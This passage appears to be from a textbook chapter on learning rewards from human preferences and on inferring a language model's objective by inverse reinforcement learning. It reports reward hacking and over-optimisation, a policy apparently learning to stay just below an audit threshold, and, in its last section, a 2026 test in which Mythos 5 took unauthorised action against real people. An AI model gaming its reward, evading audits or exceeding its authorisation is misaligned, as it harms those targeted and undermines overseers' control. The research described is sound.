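The same formula works for whole trajectories, with the total reward of each run in place of $r$. If 80 out of 100 people prefer a long trip by the cart to a short one, the best fit gives the long trip a total reward that is higher by $\ln(80/20) = 1.386$. The comparisons therefore give the same equation as the cart's log, $p - 2c = 1.386$, which again doesn't determine the step and puddle penalties separately. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

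### Three standards for recovering an objective

Recovering an objective means finding a reward function that can be used in its place. The weakest standard for success is that the reward model predicts people's judgements on comparisons left out of its training data. A stronger standard is that it ranks a given set of policies correctly. The strongest is that it stays correct when someone trains a new policy to maximise its score, because that policy may do things no earlier policy did.

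Suppose the cart can also drive over a hill, where it usually breaks down. The true returns are $-4$ for the long route, $-5$ for the short one and $-20$ for the hill. People have compared many long and short trips but hardly any hill trips. The reward model assigns the three routes returns of $-4$, $-5$ and $-2$. It predicts nearly all held-out judgements, and it correctly ranks a cart that usually goes long above one that usually goes short. But a new cart that maximises the learned reward will drive over the hill every time.

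An engineer who wrote the reward by hand and forgot about the hill could cause the same breakdown, but someone can find that mistake by reading the formula. A mistake in a learned reward comes from the data and the fitting procedure rather than from something a person wrote.

The agent in CoinRun failed differently, because its training reward was correct but it learned to go right instead of reaching the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) separates its subject from both of these cases, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) also distinguishes reward confusion from an agent's pursuit of the wrong goal. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function often shows which has happened. The reward is wrong if the bad behaviour scores higher than good behaviour,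 while a lower score means the problem lies in what the agent learned.

### What current reward models favour

Wang and colleagues used two strong public reward models as a *gold* reward, which stood in for the intended objective. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on comparisons labelled with the gold reward, then trained Qwen and Llama language models on a proxy from each family. Other language models, used as judges, agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

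The two proxies were equally accurate (79.8% on held-out comparisons) but produced very different behaviour. The team asked each trained model ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns.

| Language model | Invents details about things that do not exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RLHF | 83% | 10% |
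| Llama, before RLHF | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored confident details above admissions of uncertainty, while the Llama proxy came to score answers more highly when they explained how to look something up. The starting models already invented details most of the time, so training on the Qwen proxy made this somewhat worse, and training on the Llama proxy replaced it with a different fault.

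Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion. The models did not adopt wrong suggestions more often after training, probably because doing so earned no extra reward. A reward model's failure to penalise a flaw therefore seems to matter most when the flaw occurs alongside something the reward model scores highly.

The gold score levelled off during training and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so by this measure most of the later training achieved little but did little harm. These language models had only one to two billion parameters, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much the largest models gain from such flaws.

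### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model can predict judgements by using a feature that usually accompanies good behaviour but does not make it good. Tien and colleagues studied this *causal confusion* in three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. They added random actions to an expert's behaviour to produce runs of varying quality, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. They then fitted a reward model and used it to train a new policy.

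| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. Suppose we measure its position in centimetres from the mouth, with positive values in front and negative values behind. The true reward is highest at 0, but in runs that cover only positions from $+10$ to 0, the rule "lower values are better" fits just as well. The reward model learned roughly this rule, and the new policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

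In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate weakly with high reward in the training data, so the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. This policy averaged 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. So reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the learned reward, and the failure came from the reward itself.

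Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. The itch-scratching policy kept failing even with more data and a larger reward model. It improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

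Leaving out a relevant input can be just as damaging. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded in 97% of trials when the reward model could observe the food and in 4% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

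Similar confusions occur in language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an older anecdote about a team at OpenAI that trained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. In at least one case it ended the story it was writing, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

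### Small average error and large regret

Test accuracy and average error measure the reward model on data already collected, so both can look good even when maximising the learned reward leads to a bad choice. Suppose the carts in the data take the long route on 80% of trips, the short one on 19.9% and the hill on 0.1%. The reward model is exactly right about the long and short routes and wrong by 18 about the hill, so its average error is $0.001 \times 18 = 0.018$ per trip. But a new cart that maximises the learned reward takes the hill and gets $-20$ when it could have had $-4$, a regret of 16.

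If carts in the data take the hill once in 100,000 trips, the average error falls to 0.00018, but the regret is still 16. Making the hill route rarer can bring the average error below any positive limit without changing the regret. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a limit on a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret.

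A guarantee is possible if the data cover every option well. For a single choice such as the cart's, let $\epsilon$ be the average error and let $p_{\min}$ be the probability of the rarest route in the data. Then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

The learned reward can rank the wrong route above the best one only if its errors on the two routes add up to at least the true difference between them. Each of those errors has a weight of at least $p_{\min}$ in the average. In the first example, the limit is $0.018 / 0.001 = 18$, just above the actual regret of 16. A language model can produce so many different answers that most of them have a probability close to zero, which makes the limit so large that it is almost useless.

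Tien and colleagues saw the same gap when they added noise to the preference labels. They used EPIC, an older distance measure related to STARC, to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the data used to fit the reward model, but further from it on the states that the new policies visited.

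### Training a fresh agent

Many systems train the reward model and the policy together. The agent acts, a person compares segments of its behaviour, the reward model updates, and the agent trains on the new version. If the agent ends up behaving well, that does not necessarily mean the final reward model is good.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running task also used to test AIRL, and generated the preferences from the known true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents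 on each resulting reward model.

With more training, the original agents did better but the fresh agents did worse. This is probably because an agent that trains for longer between rounds soon behaves well, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. The reward model therefore learns little about poor behaviour, which is how a fresh agent starts out. The original agent had already learned to avoid poor behaviour under earlier versions of the reward model, so it did not need the final version to be right about it.

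McKinney and colleagues also used a small grid world with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high scores to places in it. Some fresh agents went to those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced these mistaken high scores, and every fresh agent then did at least as well as the original. Training the original agent for longer made no significant difference in small grid worlds, so the effect in HalfCheetah may not be general.

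*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the method had used during the repair. Successfully training a new agent on a reward is therefore evidence only that the reward works for about that much training.

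### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change.

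We can apply this to a cart that starts with the route frequencies above.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Trips over the hill | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | $-4.20$ | $-4.22$ |
| 2 | 0.3% | $-4.12$ | $-4.18$ |
| 1 | 0.8% | $-4.07$ | $-4.22$ |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | $-2.07$ | $-19.44$ |

At first the cart mostly replaces short trips with long ones, which improves the true return. As the penalty weakens, the hill's false reward matters more, and the true return falls while the learned return keeps rising.

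Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They introduced the set-up in which a large gold reward model replaces human judges, so that researchers can measure the true reward throughout. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), their formula for the gold reward is

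$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. The 2024 study found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

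$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises this limit by only about 41%.

They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The data therefore show sharply diminishing returns but do little to identify the exact curve. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, and it is not yet known whether the formula holds when developers train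 the policy and people supply the preferences.

### What benchmark accuracy can predict

Since training a policy is expensive, developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. How well this works depends on how they then use the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with *best-of-N* sampling, generating 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Best-of-N chooses among answers the language model already gives, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's errors.

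Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies. Reward models with very low accuracy produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. The researchers conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

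The choice of benchmark also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of policies trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports another experiment with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' performance, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. An overall score can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. In *CriticHack* (2026), the evaluation of a visual reward model for robots masked failures on the subset of cases that optimisation made more common.

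Some newer reward models write out reasons before they give a judgement. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of these judgements only weakly predicted how well the trained policies performed. A score that also considered whether the reasons were sound predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a reward model harder to exploit.

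Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and training depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives 0.500 to a common mediocre answer and 0.501 to a common good one, it ranks them correctly but pushes the policy only weakly toward the good one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

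They also proved that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. That inaccurate model is an extreme case, but in their experiments, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward because the proxy separated the policy's answers more clearly. A policy's failure to improve therefore doesn't prove that its reward model has the wrong objective.

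### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy is more and better data. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-N tests with 64 answers per prompt, the share of the gain in score that did not reflect quality fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. The source of the comparisons also matters, because a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those in the original data.

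*Iterated RLHF* addresses this by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a small language model and a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds gave the best results. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

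#### Correcting one feature at a time

Reward models often favour long answers, and an obvious correction is to penalise length. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

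When a penalty on length is added, training exploits the reward model's bias towards confident answers instead of its bias towards long ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Expressing doubt takes words, so the penalty also discourages doubt, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, one that shifts the problem to another feature and one that goes too far can all give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on the policy that goes into training, whose behaviour may not be predictable from the fixed answers. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to train a policy or select answers with the corrected reward, then check the resulting answers for changes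 in quality and other features, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all of this evidence.

#### Ensembles and audits

Combining several reward models, as in the two-room grid world, helps when their errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this method for language models, but it does not always work. Wang and colleagues compared it with a length penalty and with *audits*, in which the gold reward replaces the proxy's score for some answers during training. An audited answer was also penalised if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. Other language models judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the starting model's.

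| Training method | Answers judged better than the starting model's |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| No correction | 66.6% |
| Audits of 2% of answers, with heavy fines | 67.2% |
| Audits of 20% of answers, with light fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of answers that the main proxy scored much higher than a second one did | 73.1% |

The heavy and light fines had the same expected size, so the difference between those two rows comes from how often the audits happened. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to noise, since a few very large fines dominated the training updates. The targeted audits had the best result, but their frequency rose during training from a planned 5% of answers to 8.2%. There were also weak signs that the policy had learned to stay just below the audit threshold.

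Audits require a judge that is better than the reward model. Here the gold reward was available by design, but a developer would need people or a stronger model, and the policy could learn to exploit their mistakes too.

#### Forecasting the effect of a correction

Developers can estimate some side effects before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start with a sample of the current policy's answers and score them with the old and new reward models. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an answer's score and $f$ the amount of some feature, such as the number of headings. The predicted change in the average amount of that feature is

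$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\right],$$

where the covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ depends on the training. Suppose two answers have no headings and two have ten, and the correction lowers the scores of the two with headings by 1. The covariance is $-2.5$, so the policy should use fewer headings. The same calculation works for length or confidence, even if the developer did not intend to change them.

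The team finalized its forecasts before running 54 training runs with deliberately altered reward models. It excluded two of the eight alterations, under a rule set in advance, because they made the answers grow out of control. For the other six, the team correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies, and its forecasts explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

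Forecasting the gap between learned and gold reward was harder. The method ranked the alterations almost perfectly by their effect on this gap over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. For three real upgrades to the reward model, the order did not change. When the team repeated the calculation partway through training, the incentive created by some alterations had grown or changed sign because the policy was now producing different answers. A developer who relies on such a forecast therefore has to recompute it with new answers as training proceeds.

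## Whether a language model's behaviour reveals what it pursues

An outside auditor may have to infer a language model's objective from its answers, without access to its reward model or the comparisons used to train that reward model. Whether this is possible depends partly on what "objective" means. Three possible meanings can give different objectives for the same agent, as with the one that learned to run right in CoinRun.

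| Meaning of "objective" | In the CoinRun agent | Evidence an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward used in training | Collect the coin | Behaviour before and after training |
| A stable pattern in its choices | Mostly, go right | Behaviour in situations that separate the possible patterns |
| An internal representation of a goal | Unclear, though its critic gave the highest values just before the end wall | Measurements inside the network |

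A model's answers are direct evidence only of patterns in its choices. To infer the training reward, the auditor also needs the model as it was before training. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the best policy $\pi$ under a KL penalty gives, for a starting policy $\pi_0$ and two answers to the same prompt,

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right].$$

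Suppose a trained model answers a prompt politely 80% of the time and rudely 20% of the time. If it was polite 20% of the time before training, the training reward favoured the polite answer by $2.77\beta$. If it was already polite 80% of the time, the reward didn't distinguish between the two answers, and the model had that preference before training. The trained model behaves identically in both cases. The formula that gives $2.77\beta$ assumes that training found the best policy, which real training only approximates.

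### How IRL applies to text

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues model text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. The demonstrations are answers from a model trained with RLHF. Two later studies, by largely the same group, use a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action.

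All three studies score whole answers and follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Train a language model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.
2. Collect answers from the model before and after this training, and treat the later ones as better.
3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with a fixed neural network, and fit a reward to those numbers that scores the better answers higher.
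4. Compare this reward with the classifier or with labels of toxicity, then train the starting model on it and see whether toxicity falls.

### Recovering a reward for non-toxic text

Joselowitz and colleagues used two Pythia models that are tiny by current standards, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward used in training. However, the team had selected its data by toxicity. In a preliminary test, it used the trained model's non-toxic answers as demonstrations and contrasted them with the starting model's toxic ones. In the main experiment, it drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences at each step.

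Training with the recovered rewards also reduced toxicity on a standard set of prompts. The smaller model's toxicity rate fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence of recovery, because the original training hardly reduced toxicity and a reward with almost no effect would have given a similar rate.

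When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was only 50% accurate, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using IRL to detect poor training. But measuring that accuracy requires toxicity labels, and an auditor who doesn't know how the training went can't tell whether the accuracy is low because the training failed or because the IRL did.

The familiar ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour also appeared. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the data, and showed eight that classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. Part of this difference may be only a harmless shift in every score. They consider the variety a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits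 the task, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developers used.

#### Learning from the difficult pairs

In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues focus on pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method fits one reward to all pairs and adds a correction trained on the difficult ones, requiring a wider gap between the two scores or a more decisive preference. It also uses toxicity labels, if available, to find mistakes.

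The stricter demands provably leave fewer candidate rewards, but scaling up all the scores widens every gap between them without changing any preference. Unless something also limits the size of the scores, as in Ng and Russell's method, the stricter demands exclude small scores rather than wrong rankings.

The table gives results for Pythia-410M, with 20,000 pairs of answers per model family. AUC is the probability that the reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The STARC distance here runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

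| Method | AUC | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| With difficult pairs, using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| With difficult pairs, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues describe the version without labels as the most faithful to the true reward, but by their own figures it was further from the true reward than ordinary IRL was. It was still the best at separating toxic from non-toxic text, so a reward can improve at that task while getting worse at reproducing the scores used in training. This matters for auditing because an auditor with an unfamiliar model would usually have no labels.

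The method did produce a more useful reward for training than ordinary IRL. A model with 360 million parameters trained on this reward gave toxic answers about 6% of the time, compared with 9% when trained on the reward from ordinary IRL and 4% when trained on the true reward.

#### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a posterior over rewards, using the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons. It divides the data into five rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's posterior.

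For toxicity, the recovered reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% with an eight-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, with an existing helpfulness reward model as the true reward, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%, so the larger model hardly improved accuracy on this less clear-cut property.

When trained on the reward recovered in the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", a problem that these accuracies do not show. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic by about as much as a model trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards were usable for reducing toxicity.

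The narrowing of the posterior is weaker evidence. Five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than one round, although accuracy was about the same (75.2% and 76.0%). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the difference must come from the amount of data or the approximate fitting. A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward if the behavioural model is wrong.

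The width of the posterior may be more useful as a warning about individual texts. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, uncertainty about the reward identified the affected answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. The uncertainty also rose almost exactly in line with an answer's distance from the training data, largely because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features, which tends to grow as the features become more extreme. An auditor can therefore use the uncertainty to spot unfamiliar texts, but not to establish that the inferred objective is wrong.

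### What success with a known reward shows

These experiments show that training on a simple reward changes a model's answers in ways that an observer can use to construct a reward good enough to train on. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the original reward, had the model from before training and chose prompts likely to bring out the difference. For toxicity, they also looked for a single property that is fairly easy to recognise in text.

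Suppose the developers had also rewarded the model for recommending a sponsor's products. Prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers would give it few opportunities to recommend anything, so the reward recovered from those answers would probably miss this incentive. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward they recovered may not capture the model's broader preferences. For models whose training is unknown, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest. This requires the auditor to already suspect that property.

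### Testing for a goal in a maze

IRL assumes that the agent has an objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines this assumption using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

The simplest measure of goal-directedness is the share of an agent's moves that lie on a shortest route. This measure confuses goals with ability, because an agent may want to reach the goal square but be bad at mazes. Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 with a measure that accounts for the agent's abilities. The maze study instead altered the maze without changing its difficulty, such as by rotating it or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance, as we would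 expect if the agent was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

In some mazes the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. "Reach the goal square" is therefore an incomplete description of what the agent did. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The moves fit both a small reward for keys and a mistake about whether the key was needed, so they don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward.

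#### Reading the model's map

To separate goals from mistaken beliefs, the researchers reconstructed the maze as the model represented it, using a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But there are only four possible moves, so some of these matches would occur by chance. Over all moves, the reconstructed maze also explained behaviour less well than the real one, because a smaller share of moves was optimal in it.

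A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity to match a maze with the agent or goal in a different place, the agent's choices changed only if they replaced it in every layer at once. The evidence linking the decoded map to the agent's moves is therefore still mostly correlational.

### When beliefs and values do not determine the action

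Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model in a maze with a key and a door. They asked how often its moves followed from what it appeared to believe and value. A probe estimated the belief $q(s)$, a probability for each possible state. A simple form of maximum entropy IRL estimated the value $g(s)$ of each state from the model's own moves. If $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the *belief-action gap* is

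$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_a)\right].$$

This is the expected value lost by taking action $a$ when a better action was available, judged by the model's estimated beliefs and values.

Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is in one square and a 30% chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 0 and 3, respectively. The expected value is 1.4 for moving up and 0.9 for moving right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.5. Knowing its position would raise the best expected value from 1.4 to 2.3. Okcu and colleagues report this increase of 0.9 separately, as the value of knowing the state, so that they don't count uncertainty as inconsistency.

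Over 3,194 decisions, the model's moves were more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values after it had reasoned in writing than when it had to answer immediately, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probe's accuracy at finding the agent's exact position in held-out states also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%.

The value functions are the weak part of this measurement. In held-out states, they predicted only 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning, while random guessing would get 25%. The two gaps also come from separately fitted value functions, so some of the difference between them may come from the fitting.

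In a control experiment in a four-room maze, the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when the researchers trained it on shortest-path moves, but 45.4% when they trained it on the language model's own. The method can therefore recover the ordering of states behind consistent behaviour. Its poor predictions of the language model's moves suggest that no simple value function of this kind explains them, though a richer one might.

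In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are few, and the question may have brought out information that the model had not used when choosing its move. A larger analysis tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the model's six reports about its surroundings switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases.

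The written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An observer who logs only mazes and moves therefore misses a strong influence on the moves. If IRL explains every odd move by a preference, it will attribute some behaviour to the reward that actually came from the reasoning.

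### Weighing competing aims

A language model may also balance several aims, in which case it is useful to ask how much weight it gives to each. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, which are four descriptions and their negations.

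The psychological model assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, with a total utility of

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}.$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high when the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high when the listener comes away thinking the cake was good. $U_{\text{pre}}$ is high when the listener infers the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter $\phi$ describes that balance, from 0 for kindness to 1 for honesty. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights and $\phi$ from the language model's choices, which is IRL with the form of the reward fixed in advance.

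The models tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and were current in early 2025. When given no instructions about what to prioritise, models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than those that did not. Instructions also changed the weights predictably. Telling a model to be informative raised its weight on information, and telling it to make the listener feel good moved $\phi$ sharply towards kindness and raised the weight on self-presentation. People given similar instructions in the original study changed much less.

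These models' choices therefore follow measurable patterns, but the patterns depend heavily on the instructions. If an audit uses only one prompt, the weights it infers for different considerations reflect both the model and that prompt.

The team also tracked the weights during preference training, using two open-weight models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to have a larger lasting effect on the weights than the preference data or the training method did. So in practice, as with the polite answers above, the final pattern alone doesn't reveal what training rewarded.

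The weights are easy to interpret because the researchers chose the three aims beforehand. If a language model picks its words for some other reason, the fit will still divide its behaviour among those three. On held-out answers, the inferred parameters had about half the squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 against 0.06), so they contain some information, but beating random parameters is not a demanding test. Murthy and colleagues also suggest that low weights on information and kindness and a high weight on appearing kind could indicate flattery. They have not yet tested this on models deliberately trained to flatter.

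### Changing one fact to test a motive

An observer who can rerun a scenario can test an explanation more directly by changing the fact it depends on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised action against real people. One possible explanation was that the model had mistaken them for part of the simulation.

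If the model targeted people only because it believed they were not real, telling it that they were real should have made it stop. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a test in which the institute's researchers restarted the model from a standard summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The edit did not lower the rate of unauthorised action, and the model often acknowledged the harm when asked.

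The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the model lacked the information. At least two others remain. The model may have read the statement and still treated the target as simulated, or it may have accepted the statement and given it little weight. Its written reasoning often concluded that the targets were simulated, which supports the first explanation in at least some runs. To distinguish the two reliably, researchers would need to change what the model believes, and editing its instructions doesn't guarantee that.

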